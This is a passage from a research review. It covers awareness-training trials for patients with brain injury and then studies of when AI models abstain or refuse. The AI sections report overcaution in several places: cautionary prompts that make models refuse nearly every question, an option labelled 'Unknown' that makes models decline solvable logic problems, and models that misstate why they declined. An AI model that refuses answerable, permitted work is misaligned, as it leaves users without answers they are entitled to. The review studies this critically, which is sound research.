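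The two groups started at about 16 on a 30-point awareness scale, and the program group then improved significantly more than the control group. Its largest gains, of more than one standard deviation, were in awareness of particular deficits and of what those deficits prevented patients from doing. Patients who began with the least awareness improved the most, which Villalobos and colleagues take as a reason to give them priority. That inference is shaky because people who score unusually low once tend to score higher the next time even without treatment, and patients who start near the top of the scale have little room to improve.

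The program clearly changed what patients said. A clinician scored awareness of disability by asking whether the patient could do things like drive, cook or live alone, and giving points for realistic answers. The program had covered many of the same topics. A patient who learned in the seventh session that he shouldn't drive could earn full marks for saying so, even if he still tried to drive later that day. The researchers did not measure everyday performance after treatment or do any follow-up.

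A program in Valencia offers some evidence of changed behavior. Llorens, Noé and colleagues (2015), in *Videogame-based group therapy to improve self-awareness and social skills*, had 42 patients play a digital board game for an hour a week over six months. In the game, teams climbed a mountain by answering questions about brain injury, discussing awkward situations and doing exercises such as putting on socks and shoes with one hand. A therapist led a discussion of the answers. The number of patients with poor awareness of their deficits fell from 16 to 3, and the number with clinically significant behavioral problems from 28 to 18.

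Llorens and colleagues had no control group, and their patients had been injured only about seven and a half months earlier on average, when many would still have been recovering. *Socratic guided feedback therapy after acquired brain injury* (2024) later compared usual care with a treatment in which therapists avoid confrontation and guide patients to reflect on their own performance. The 64 patients came from rehabilitation centers in the Netherlands and Belgium and had been injured less than three months earlier on average. Awareness improved in both groups, so the new treatment would have looked successful if there had been no usual-care group.

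One measure of awareness did improve with the Socratic treatment between 9 and 12 months, while it worsened under usual care. The groups did not differ significantly in mood, motivation, quality of life or social participation. In *Know thyself*, a doctoral thesis that includes the trial, Terneusen (2023) suggests that patients may need time at home to discover their limits, so a benefit could appear late. But a single difference among many measurements may well be due to chance. Terneusen also points out that the treatment was meant to improve self-monitoring, while the trial's interview and questionnaire mostly measure general beliefs about oneself. The number of sessions ranged from 1 to 162, so some patients barely received the treatment.

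### Working around the patient's awareness

Other treatments try to make a patient safe and capable without first changing what he believes, for example by building habits. People with severe memory loss can often still learn a sequence of actions through repetition, even if they don't remember the lessons. But a patient who forgets that an action was wrong may repeat it until it becomes part of the routine, so errorless training prevents mistakes from the start. The patient doesn't have to notice an error or agree that he is prone to making one.

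Ownsworth and colleagues describe good evidence that errorless learning helps people with severe memory impairments acquire information and skills. But the learning is very specific, so a man who has learned to cook a stir-fry in his own kitchen may struggle if the recipe changes. They recommend errorless learning for fairly fixed skills, such as using the alarm on a mobile phone, and error-based training for tasks that vary. Errorless training also requires a therapist to stay close and anticipate every mistake, but patients seem to find it encouraging. In their trial, depression, anxiety and stress fell in the errorless group, while the error-based group's mood did not change significantly.

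Another approach is to put the reminder in the patient's surroundings. In a 2002 study by Manly and colleagues, ten patients divided their time among tasks based on running a hotel, such as compiling bills and looking up telephone numbers. Random beeps prompted them to think about their overall goal, and the National Academies committee credits the beeps with improving performance. Fish and colleagues asked 20 patients to make telephone calls at set times and sent them alerts on some days. The alerts did not mention the calls, but the patients did significantly better on the days they received them. In both studies, patients seem to have known what they were supposed to do and needed only an interruption to remember it.

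A checklist reminds patients to act and also tells them the next step, which suits a common pattern in impaired self-awareness. A clinical rating scale that Terneusen reproduces lists, among the typical signs, that patients struggle to start and monitor unstructured tasks but can manage when someone tells them what to do step by step. The earlier case of the woman who used a checklist successfully without any change in her general awareness fits this pattern, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

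Supervision goes further, since another person does the monitoring. Its benefits are easy to understand but hard to test, because it would be wrong to leave patients in a control group alone with a hot stove. It is also expensive. Both groups in the trial comparing error-based and errorless learning needed an average of 75 to 80 hours of support a week before treatment, and more than 60 afterwards.

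These methods still depend partly on the patient's awareness. A patient who sees nothing wrong with his memory has little reason to open a checklist, and Villalobos and colleagues note that people with poor awareness tend to be reluctant to use such aids. Habits and alarms depend less on the patient's agreement once they are in place, but someone else usually has to set them up.

### Which component did the work?

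The controlled trials give the following results, each relative to the comparison group.

| Trial | Patients | Awareness | Performance | Untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Man | 21 | Better | No difference | No evidence of wider gains |
| Goverover and colleagues | 20 | No difference | Better | No difference on broader measures |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 54 | Better, as measured by errors | Fewer errors | Not tested |
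| Ownsworth and colleagues | 54 | Better, but not at six months | Higher caregiver ratings, but not at six months | Better on a similar task, no difference on a dissimilar one |
| Villalobos and colleagues | 60 | Better | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Socratic guided feedback therapy after acquired brain injury* | 64 | Little difference | No difference in social participation | Not tested |

Nearly all of these treatments combined several components. Cheng and Man's patients received education and also practiced judging themselves against goals, so either could explain their gains in awareness. The Madrid program mixed lectures, scans, test reports and discussion with other patients, and any one of them might have been enough. Ownsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their two treatments differed in several ways. Besides making more mistakes, the error-based patients had to recall the steps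 of a recipe, while the errorless patients copied them. Students learn better when they have to retrieve what they have studied, so some of the benefit may have come from recall rather than from making errors.

The video trial comes closest to isolating a component. The better and worse treatments both included verbal feedback, so the advantage must have come from adding the video. In Goverover's trial, both groups practiced identical tasks, and adding prediction, self-assessment, feedback and a journal for one group improved performance. The trial can't separate the effects of these additions, but practice alone is unlikely to explain the result.

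It is unclear whether patients who already have good external aids also benefit from awareness training. *The efficacy of prospective memory rehabilitation plus metacognitive skills training for adults*, a 2017 trial protocol, describes a design that could answer this. Two groups learn to use memory aids for 90 minutes a week over six weeks. One group then spends half an hour on awareness training, and the other the same time on a filler activity. Any difference between the groups should come from the awareness training, since both get the same help with memory and the same amount of attention.

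An older review, *Review of Self-Awareness and Its Clinical Application in Stroke Rehabilitation* (Leung and Liu, 2011), is more positive about awareness treatment as a whole. It examined 17 studies and linked such treatment to greater safety, independence and employability. But it included observational studies and patients with various kinds of brain injury, so better awareness may sometimes have been a sign of recovery rather than its cause.

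Improving other mental abilities doesn't reliably improve awareness either. Sigala and colleagues describe an evaluation of the STEP program, which taught problem-solving strategies to 98 people with moderate to severe injuries. Their executive function (abilities such as planning and self-control) improved significantly, but their self-awareness did not. The INCOG 2.0 guidelines accordingly recommend strategy training for executive problems and feedback for poor awareness.

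The guidelines also warn that self-monitoring "does not cut across domains". A patient may know that his memory is poor and still not notice that he reasons badly, so therapists have to address each problem separately. For patients with no awareness at all, Sigala and colleagues advise against starting with exercises that rely on self-monitoring. They suggest starting with structured tasks in a supported setting, where the patient gets feedback during the task.

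## Do cautionary instructions make models abstain when they should?

Instructions can make a model abstain much more often. In the most dramatic example, from robotics, a short written policy raised two models' abstention rates from under 20% to around 90%. It is harder to show that an instruction makes a model abstain on the right questions, and some of the best-known experiments did not measure this.

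### A policy for robots

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested models that process images and text and could plan a robot's actions. Each model received a photo and an instruction, then wrote what it would do, but no robot carried out the plan. The 6,069 instructions each had one of eight flaws. Some referred to an object that wasn't there or were unclear, such as "move that over there." Others were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, or contradictory, such as handing over a block without touching it. Others were based on a false assumption, such as turning off a monitor that was already off.

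With an ordinary prompt, the best of six models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39% of the instructions. The worst, Qwen 3.5 27B, abstained on 9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 abstained on 13%. GPT-5.4 most often failed by picking one plausible object without asking which one the user wanted. It also invented objects, such as a red card beside a box.

The researchers then added an abstention policy to the prompt and tested two models on 1,000 of the instructions. The policy described abstaining as "a valid and expected robot behavior" and listed the situations that call for it, such as a missing object or contradictory requirements. Abstention rose from 18.2% to 90.8% in Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, and from 15.4% to 88.3% in GPT-5.4 Mini. With worked examples instead of the list, the rates were 90.5% and 76.0%, and with both they were 93.6% and 88.6%.

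These effects are very large, but the test was unusually favorable to the policy. The eight situations on the list match the eight flaws that Yeke and colleagues used to write the instructions, so the policy described exactly what the models had to detect. A developer writing a prompt for a real kitchen robot can't list every problem in advance.

Every test instruction was also flawed, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The policy told the models to carry out clear and feasible tasks, and one of the worked examples had the robot pick up a blue sponge. But the researchers did not score any tasks of that kind, so the results don't show whether the policy made the robots refuse none of the tasks they should have carried out or nearly all of them.

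Some of the flaws are debatable too. If a table holds two red bowls and someone says "pick up the red bowl", many people would just take one. The benchmark counts this as a failure to abstain. Before the policy, the six models abstained on only 2.6% of such ambiguous requests, which scores poorly but might be what some users prefer.

Even under the policy, GPT-5.4 Mini acted on roughly one flawed instruction in nine. Its abstention rate varied by kind of flaw, falling between 50% and 97% for most kinds. The average across the eight kinds was 82%, lower than its overall rate of 88.3%, so it tended to do worse on the rarer kinds. The Gemini model was more consistent, abstaining at least 84% of the time on most kinds.

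### A broader test

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets and includes both questions that models should answer and more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: those with no known answer, those with a false premise, those whose answers may have changed since the model's training, those that are subjective, those that lack necessary context, and those whose intent is unclear.

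The definition of abstention is broad and covers any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that expresses uncertainty, adds caveats, answers only part of a question or corrects its premise. If someone asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, "Leopards don't have wings" counts as abstaining. A small Llama model graded the responses, and its grades matched those of human graders 88% of the time.

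Even by this standard, the best model on average, Qwen 2.5 32B, had an abstention recall of only 71%. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions and close to zero on a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all the patient's details. Larger models weren't reliably better: the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights had recall of 66%, 64% and 68%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about current models from the exact figures. The robotics results suggest that newer models still have the problem, at least with instructions about images.

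Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a long system prompt. It includes facts about the model's limits, such as its lack of internet access and its December 2023 knowledge cutoff. It also includes instructions to say "I don't know" instead of guessing when there isn't enough evidence to answer a question, and to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption.

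This prompt raised recall in both ordinary models and models trained for step-by-step reasoning. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly. This is much better evidence than the robotics study's, because a model that began refusing everything would have lost precision.

False abstentions can increase even when precision is stable, though. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones. Without the prompt, a model abstains on 50 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones, so its precision is 50 out of 55, or 91%. With the prompt, it abstains on 80 and 8. Its precision is still 91%, but it now declines 8% of the questions it should answer instead of 5%. Most users would probably accept 3 more false abstentions in exchange for 30 more correct ones.

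### Does the prompt fix anything?

Kirichenko and colleagues think the prompt is useful but unlikely to fix what they call a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". They did not test this claim directly, and their results are some evidence against its strongest version.

If the models couldn't distinguish flawed questions from sound ones, telling them to abstain on flawed questions would have made them abstain more on both, and precision would have fallen toward the share of flawed questions in the test. Precision didn't fall significantly, so the models must have been able to recognize at least some of the flaws they had previously ignored. For those questions, they lacked an instruction to look for the flaw, or permission to point it out.

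The view is more plausible for questions the prompt doesn't describe. Like the robot policy, this prompt describes the kinds of question on which the researchers wanted the models to abstain. A model could follow it by checking each question against a list, without getting any better at judging whether it has enough evidence. Neither study tested this, which would require a prompt that names some kinds of flaw and questions that have other kinds.

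The other argument for a deeper problem comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall fell from 66% to 46% in one pair and from 71% to 43% in the other. The paper reports the average drop as 24%, but it is 24 percentage points; the relative drops were about 30% and 39%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points.

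Reasoning training doesn't always lower recall this much. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, slightly below the 69% of its ordinary GPT-4o. In another family of models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, lowered recall by only one or two points. The two large drops may therefore be due as much to how developers trained those particular models as to reasoning in general.

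### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

The reasoning often contains doubt that is missing from the answer. In one example, the researchers took a calculus problem about a ladder sliding down a wall and deleted everything except the four answer choices and the final question, which was how fast the top of the ladder was moving when it was 3 meters above the ground.

The reasoning model s1.1 detected almost immediately that the problem didn't give the ladder's length. It considered whether the user had forgotten it, tried 5 meters because textbooks often use that length, then 6 meters, and worked backwards from the answer choices. It never found a solution, but it gave 6√2 meters per second as its final answer without mentioning the missing length.

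In the ladder example, s1.1 may not have known that the question was unanswerable, even though it expressed doubt. Developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work at length, so it also expresses doubt on questions it can answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues had the grader read the reasoning along with the answer, recall rose but precision fell, especially for this model. Its doubts were therefore a less reliable sign of a flawed question than they appear in that example.

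The experiment may also have pushed the model to give an answer. Once its reasoning ended or ran out of space, the researchers added the words "Final Answer:" and let it continue. A model that has been going in circles is likely to supply an answer when it has to complete that phrase. The procedure follows the model developers' own, so it tests the model fairly as it was meant to be used, but it may exaggerate how often the model would answer despite its own doubts in an ordinary conversation.

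### Is the extra abstention selective?

The most negative finding on prompting comes from Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*. They were testing steering, a different way to make models abstain, which finds patterns of internal activity associated with abstaining and strengthens them while the model processes a question. For comparison, they also tried a prompt that told the model not to guess and to respond "unanswerable" if a question couldn't be answered from the image, for instance because a key object was missing.

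The prompt worked very badly on UNK-VQA, a set of questions about images. Without the prompt, a version of LLaVA with 7 billion weights correctly refused 33.2% of the unanswerable questions and correctly answered 37.5% of the answerable ones. With it, the model scored 93.8% and 6.1%, close to the 100% and 0% it would have scored by refusing every question. Hasanov and colleagues call prompting a "coarse global control" that makes a model more cautious everywhere.

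Their other results don't support such a sweeping description. One way to check is to compare the results with what indiscriminate refusal would produce. Suppose the prompt reduces correct answers from 80% to 72%, a loss of one tenth. If the model were refusing indiscriminately, it would also refuse about a tenth of the unanswerable questions it used to answer. Refusing more of them than that is a sign of selectivity.

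The table applies this calculation to each of the paper's main tests. The three MM-UPD rows come from another set of questions about images. The last two rows come from text questions in Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark. A small Qwen model answered these with "image" changed to "text" in the prompt.

| Test | Correct answers, before and after the prompt | Correct refusals before | Correct refusals expected if indiscriminate | Actual correct refusals |
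|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 37.5% → 6.1% | 33.2% | 89% | 93.8% |
| MM-UPD, right answer missing from the choices | 81.1% → 75.7% | 32.3% | 37% | 56.1% |
| MM-UPD, choices don't fit the question | 78.8% → 73.8% | 65.3% | 68% | 87.2% |
| MM-UPD, question doesn't fit the image | 76.3% → 63.0% | 78.1% | 82% | 97.1% |
| Math problems | 71.3% → 67.5% | 71.0% | 73% | 82.4% |
| Questions that require combining several facts | 48.3% → 36.0% | 83.3% | 88% | 90.9% |

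On UNK-VQA and on the questions that require combining several facts, the prompt raised correct refusals little more than indiscriminate refusal would have. On the other four tests, it raised them far more. When the right answer was missing from the choices, for example, correct refusals rose by about 24 points, while indiscriminate refusal would have raised them by less than 5. This rough calculation probably understates how selective the refusals were, because it treats every lost correct answer as a refusal when some may have been new mistakes.

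UNK-VQA may have been a special case because the model did so poorly on it. Even without the prompt, it got only 37.5% of the questions labeled answerable right, choosing from four options, one of which was "Unanswerable". If a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, it is reasonable for this model to refuse nearly all of these questions, even though its accuracy on them collapses.

Prompting also compares better with steering than Hasanov and colleagues suggest. MM-UPD pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable version, and its main score is the share of pairs in which the model gets both right. Averaged over the three tests, this share was 38% without any intervention, 44% with steering, 47% with the prompt and 49% with both. Hasanov and colleagues say that steering beat the prompt on all three tests, but by their own figures the prompt did better on two. Steering has a clearer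 advantage on UNK-VQA and the math problems. It increased refusals on both, and it lost far fewer correct answers than the prompt did on UNK-VQA and slightly fewer on the math problems.

Both models in these experiments are small, and a larger model might have applied the same prompt more selectively. But the results show that the same instruction can make the same model abstain fairly selectively on one set of questions and almost indiscriminately on another. A developer can't assume that a prompt that worked on one kind of question will work on another.

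### When an extra option causes abstention

Nearly all of the abstention discussed so far was on flawed questions that no one could answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied abstention on problems that do have an answer. They gave three models 1,000 logic problems, each with a list of facts and a conclusion to judge as true or false. Then they repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option.

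When the models were given the option to answer "Unknown", their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, and they chose it on 34.5% of the problems. The worst case was GPT-5.4-nano on a set of artificial problems that can take up to 20 steps to solve. It solved 62% of them without the option but declined to answer 69% when the option was available. The researchers call this "Abstention Inflation".

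The effect almost disappeared on ordinary multiple-choice questions. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth choice to questions on science, medicine and other subjects, accuracy fell by about 1 point, and no model chose "Unknown" more than 7.4% of the time on any set of questions.

Models chose an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", almost as often as the "Unknown" option it replaced. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option is enough to trigger abstention, whatever its wording, and that training may have taught models to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining.

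Their prompts suggest a simpler explanation, that the trigger may have been the third option combined with a change in the instruction. When they added the option, they also began asking whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", and they kept that wording when they swapped in the random words. A model that read it and saw the choices "True", "False" and "Triangular" could work out that "Triangular" stood for "undetermined", as a person probably would. The multiple-choice version didn't mention undetermined answers, which might partly explain why the option had so little effect there.

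### How much of it is false abstention?

The models' abstentions on the logic problems were far from random. On a separate set of problems where "Unknown" was correct, they chose it 85.1% of the time. Recall minus false abstention, the measure Zong and colleagues use, is therefore about 0.51.

To test whether the models could have solved the problems they declined, Ling and colleagues showed them their earlier responses and made them choose between true and false. The models got 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share k of these problems and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, which equals 66% when k is about 32%. By this estimate, the models could solve roughly a third of the problems they declined.

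Even that may be too high. The follow-up prompt gave the models a second attempt, told them to pay more attention and overcome the limits of their ability, and assured them that the problem could be solved. They may have got some answers right because of the extra effort, so they might not have known those answers the first time.

Whether it was a mistake to decline these problems depends on the penalty for errors. At 66% accuracy, the model should answer if the penalty makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, but not if the threshold is 75%. The prompts didn't specify a penalty. Declining would reasonably annoy a user who wanted the model's best guess, but not one who wanted only reliable answers.

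The models chose "Unknown" more often as the number of steps increased, but the rate could exceed 20% even for fairly easy problems that took one to three steps. They were also consistent, declining about two-thirds of these problems all three times when the researchers repeated the ones they had declined. Among versions of Google's Gemma, the two smaller models abstained more after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, but the two larger ones showed almost no difference.

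Ling and colleagues also argue that the models' reasoning often reached the right answer, which the last stage of processing replaced with "Unknown". Their evidence for this is weak. They used a separate program to read a conclusion from the reasoning behind each abstention. It found the right answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, as they acknowledge in an appendix. Another reason for caution about the exact figures is that a partner company ran the three main models on its own computers, and the researchers say these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

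### Having a model check itself

Instead of telling a model when to abstain, researchers can make it examine its answer first. Hasanov and colleagues tested two simple ways to do this. In one, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and discarded the answer if the model gave too low a probability to the word "True". In the other, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and discarded answers with low scores.

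The true-or-false check was less erratic than the abstention prompt. On UNK-VQA, the check raised correct refusals from 33% to 49% and reduced correct answers from 38% to 30%, whereas the prompt nearly eliminated correct answers. On the math problems, the check did slightly better than the prompt on both correct refusals and correct answers. On MM-UPD, the two were about equal, each getting both questions right in 47% of pairs.

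Asking for a confidence rating was much less useful. It raised correct refusals on the math problems by less than 2 points and changed nothing on the questions that require combining several facts, though it helped somewhat on UNK-VQA. The model makes nearly the same judgment in both checks, so the difference may come from how the researchers measured that judgment. The probability of the word "True" can vary continuously, while a model that has to write a number may give a similar one every time.

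The comparison with prompting isn't entirely fair. The researchers chose the cutoff for each check by trying it on separate questions and keeping the one that scored best, whereas they didn't adjust the prompt. More importantly, the model didn't decide whether to abstain. It supplied a signal, and the researchers' program discarded the answer. (When the prompt states a cutoff and the model has to apply it, results can differ, as a later section explains.)

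Having a model think for longer doesn't produce the same benefit. When Yeke and colleagues varied how much GPT-5.4 Mini reasoned before responding to the flawed robot instructions, it abstained on 14.2% of them with no reasoning, 14.8% with a little and 9.8% with a lot. They suggest that extra reasoning helps a model construct a workaround. Kirichenko and colleagues found more mixed results. Longer reasoning made s1.1 less likely to abstain on some sets of questions, while changing o1's reasoning effort made little difference on two sets of math problems. On a set of science questions, o1 did best at its default, middle setting.

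Models may also misjudge why they abstained. Ling and colleagues asked models that had answered "Unknown" whether the problem was too difficult or couldn't be answered by anyone from the facts given. The models chose the second explanation at least 94.6% of the time, although every one of these problems had a definite answer. A model's explanation for abstaining is therefore poor evidence about whether the fault lies with the question or with the model. The result doesn't show that the models were hiding an ability they knew they had, because a model that overlooks a proof may well conclude that there isn't one.

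### Limits, permissions and rules

Most of the successful prompts tell the model to abstain in specific circumstances. There is much less evidence about prompts that only describe a model's limits.

The robotics study tested this by accident, because even its ordinary prompt listed the robot's abilities: inspecting the scene through the image, handling objects and moving around. More than 1,000 of the instructions required something else, such as smell or hearing. GPT-5.4 abstained on only 8.5% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six models, on 44.8%. Asked whether an item smelled bad, GPT-5.4 proposed taking it to "an odor sensor area", which did not exist. The models had the information they needed to recognize the problem but usually didn't act on it.

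This result suggests that describing a limit isn't enough, but the test was weak. The prompt listed what the robot could do without stating outright that it couldn't smell or hear. Its instruction to give an "action-oriented" response about how the robot would complete the task also encouraged the models to look for a way around the problem. A prompt with the sentence "you have no sense of smell" might have worked much better, but Yeke and colleagues didn't try one without also adding a rule.

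Permission to abstain could also matter. Their policy included both permission and a list of situations, and the version with worked examples included the same general permission, so neither shows the effect of permission alone. An "Unknown" option is a kind of permission, and models rarely used it in the multiple-choice tests from Ling and colleagues. This is limited evidence, because those questions all had answers and the models got most of them right, so there was often little reason to choose "Unknown".

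It is even harder to tell which part of the prompt from Kirichenko and colleagues helped, because it mixes statements about the model's limits with rules for unanswerable and unclear questions, and they tested it only as a whole. The rules seem more likely to have produced most of the improvement, since they apply directly to the benchmark's flawed questions, while a fact such as having no internet access is irrelevant to a math problem with a missing number. Stating the knowledge cutoff could still have helped with questions about recent events.

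Bare cautions, such as "you may be wrong, so be careful", are the least understood. None of these four studies tested one. The "be very careful" prompt that Kumaran and colleagues used doesn't count, because it included an explicit option to decline. A direct test would give the same model a caution, a statement of its limits, permission to abstain and a rule in separate prompts, then score its responses to both flawed and sound questions under each prompt. That would take little more work than the experiments researchers have already run.

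## Does giving a model its own failure record help?

A failure record can show a model which kinds of task it tends to get wrong, which a general caution does not. In experiments, these records have made some models much more selective about which tasks they attempt, but have left others almost unchanged. Behavior changed most clearly when researchers also told the model what to do with its record.

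### Scores, instructions and enforcement

The ninth experiment in Wang's benchmark compares several ways of using a model's record. It used the 597 two-domain tasks, though the main analysis includes only the 297 that were identical for every model. A model could answer each of a task's two parts itself, or hand it over by using a tool or deferring to someone else. A domain counted as weak for a model if the model's accuracy there on the earlier questions was below its own median.

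In the baseline condition, the models received no information about themselves. In the next two, they received their scores, first alone and then with an instruction on how to act on them. In the last condition, an outside program used the scores to decide which parts the models could attempt, instead of leaving the final decision to them.

The main measure is the confident failure rate, the share of weak-domain parts that a model attempted and got wrong. It averaged 0.600 at baseline, 0.605 with the scores, 0.514 with the scores and the instruction, and 0.143 with outside enforcement.

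The scores alone had no detectable effect on this measure, but adding the instruction lowered the failure rate by 9 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004). This result contradicts Wang's conclusion in the abstract that "only architectural constraint is effective".

The scores alone had no effect, which is less surprising than it looks because a model can't work out from its record how sure it should be before it answers. The confidence it needs depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether someone else would do better. The paper doesn't print the prompts for these conditions, so it is unclear how much information the models were given about either.

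No condition included the instruction without the scores, so it is also unclear whether the scores added anything. A plain instruction to hand over difficult parts might have worked just as well.

### What the failure rate leaves out

The large drop under enforcement comes partly from how failures are counted. A failure counts only if the model attempts the part, so taking parts away from the model automatically removes failures, and a program that took away every part would get the best possible score, 0.

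An appendix shows this problem when Wang applies different hand-over rules to the models' baseline responses. Handing over every weak-domain part necessarily gives a failure rate of 0.0%. Handing over the same number of parts, but choosing those the model was least confident about, gives 31.7%. The confidence rule also catches likely mistakes in strong domains, which the measure doesn't count, yet the paper presents the difference as an advantage of routing by domain.

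The size of the drop varies within the paper too. The headline result is 76%, a comparison table gives 62%, and the drop is about 60% in each of the two settings where Wang tried enforcement. A sensitivity test gives 53% under the paper's main definition of a weak domain. In the data that Wang checked for gaps, 28% of the parts were missing because requests to the models failed, and counting missing data as errors gives 55.5%. One figure lists the number of models as both 10 and 16. DeepSeek-V3's baseline failure rate appears as 1.000, which would mean that it attempted every weak-domain part and got them all wrong. This is hard to believe, because it got 39% of the earlier questions right.

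All of these versions show a large drop, so the direction isn't in doubt. But the 76% is not a figure to rely on.

### Did the models hand over the right parts?

A better test is whether the models would have got the handed-over parts wrong. Wang reports how many parts 11 of the models attempted and how many they got right. The last column below shows the percentage of attempted parts that each model got right.

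| Condition | Confident failure rate (16 models) | Handed over (11 models) | Attempted and right | Accuracy on attempted parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 0.600 | 10.2% | 32.4% | 36% |
| Scores | 0.605 | 15.3% | 31.0% | 37% |
| Scores and instruction | 0.514 | 23.5% | 28.8% | 38% |
| Outside enforcement | 0.143 | 54.3% | 21.0% | 46% |

With the scores and the instruction, the models handed over an extra 13.3% of the parts, and their correct answers fell by 3.6 percentage points. This means they would have got about 27% of the extra parts right. If they had chosen which parts to hand over at random, they would have got 36% of them right, so they were somewhat selective.

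The outside program handed over an extra 44.1% of the parts and lost 11.4 points by doing so, a ratio of 26%. This calculation is rough, since it averages over models and assumes that their other answers didn't change. But it suggests that the instructed models chose what to hand over almost as well as the program did, and handed over far less.

Handing a part over helps only if the recipient can do it. The paper's most optimistic figures assume that the recipient always gets it right, but in a separate set of 540 handed-over parts, human reviewers and tools were right only 50.2% of the time. Wang calculates that if the recipient is right half the time, enforcement raises overall success from 37.3% to 47.5%.

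Most of that gain comes from the receiver being more accurate than the models. The program hands over about half of the parts, and if it picked them at random, success would rise to about 43.6%. So roughly 6 of the 10 points come from handing over that many parts, whichever they are, and 4 from picking the weak domains. If the receiver were equally accurate on every part, handing over everything would raise success further, to 50%.

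Wang also reports that 38.7% of the hand-overs were unnecessary, because the model would not have failed on its own. That may be acceptable if the model hands the task to a calculator, but less so if it takes up an expert's time.

The models tested are old by now. They include Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, and the only leading commercial model is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty people who tried the same kind of task had a failure rate of zero, but they had done about as well as possible on the earlier questions, so they had few real weaknesses to act on.

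### Learning from failed contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) gave models a record of their own successes and failures instead of their scores. Each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row. Each contract was for a short Python program and paid $1 if the code worked but cost the model $1 if it didn't. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had passed. The model could see all its earlier offers, decisions and outcomes.

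The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models could solve and 193 that none could. They ran 512 trials, one for every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so the chance that a model could do the next task was always 50%. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that could perfectly tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones would earn 50 cents per contract.

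By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts, far fewer than at the start, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned close to nothing. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models stayed overconfident, predicting success more than half the time on average even at the ninth contract.

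In the system prompt, Barkan and colleagues also told the models that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence and that they "should be more judicious in the future". Before each new offer, they reminded the models to reflect on their results. The models had both a record and an instruction on how to use it, as Wang's models did when they improved. Since the instruction was there from the start, it can't by itself explain why behavior changed between the first contract and the ninth, but the record might have had little effect without it.

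### More profit from the same discrimination

The gains came mostly from declining more contracts. Discrimination improved only slightly in most models and got worse in several of the smaller ones. A little algebra shows how a model could earn more without getting much better at telling the tasks apart.

Suppose a model accepts a share A of the contracts it can fulfill and a share B of those it can't. Half of the contracts are of each kind, so its average profit per contract, in dollars, is

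(A − B)/2.

Now suppose the model tends to give solvable tasks a 95% chance and unsolvable ones 85%, with some overlap. If it accepts anything above 50%, it accepts everything, so A and B are both 1 and it earns nothing. If a few failures lead it to raise its threshold to 90%, it might accept 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, which earns 20 cents per contract. It still ranks the tasks exactly as before, but the old threshold was too low for the ranking to affect which contracts it accepted.

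Declining at random wouldn't have helped, because A and B would have stayed equal. This makes profit more informative here than the score was in the earlier 100-question example, where a model could lose less by skipping questions at random.

The experiment reveals less about self-knowledge, though, because all the models could solve the same tasks and failed the same ones. The contracts therefore didn't test any model's particular weaknesses, and the models may have learned only that this kind of contract was harder than it looked.

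### Decisions that fit the estimates

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions followed from their stated estimates. For each level of profit so far, they found the confidence threshold that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds predicted nearly all of every model's decisions. The researchers conclude that the models decide roughly rationally given their estimates, but badly because the estimates are too high.

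The thresholds also imply how heavily a model weighs losses against gains. A model that only maximized expected profit would accept any contract with an estimated chance of success above 50%. If a model has earned nothing so far and its threshold is 80%, 0.8 times the weight it gives to gaining a dollar must equal 0.2 times the weight it gives to losing one, so a loss counts four times as much as a gain. All the models were risk-averse by this measure, which helps explain why a small drop in confidence led some of them to decline many more contracts.

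Risk aversion isn't the only possible explanation for a high threshold. A model might demand 80% because it treats its own estimates as inflated, which would be sensible, since they are. Both explanations predict the same decisions. The models also had to give the estimate and the decision together in one line, so it isn't surprising that the two agree. (Whether models misjudge their limits or fail to act on good judgments is a wider dispute, which the next section takes up.)

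### Replaying a record

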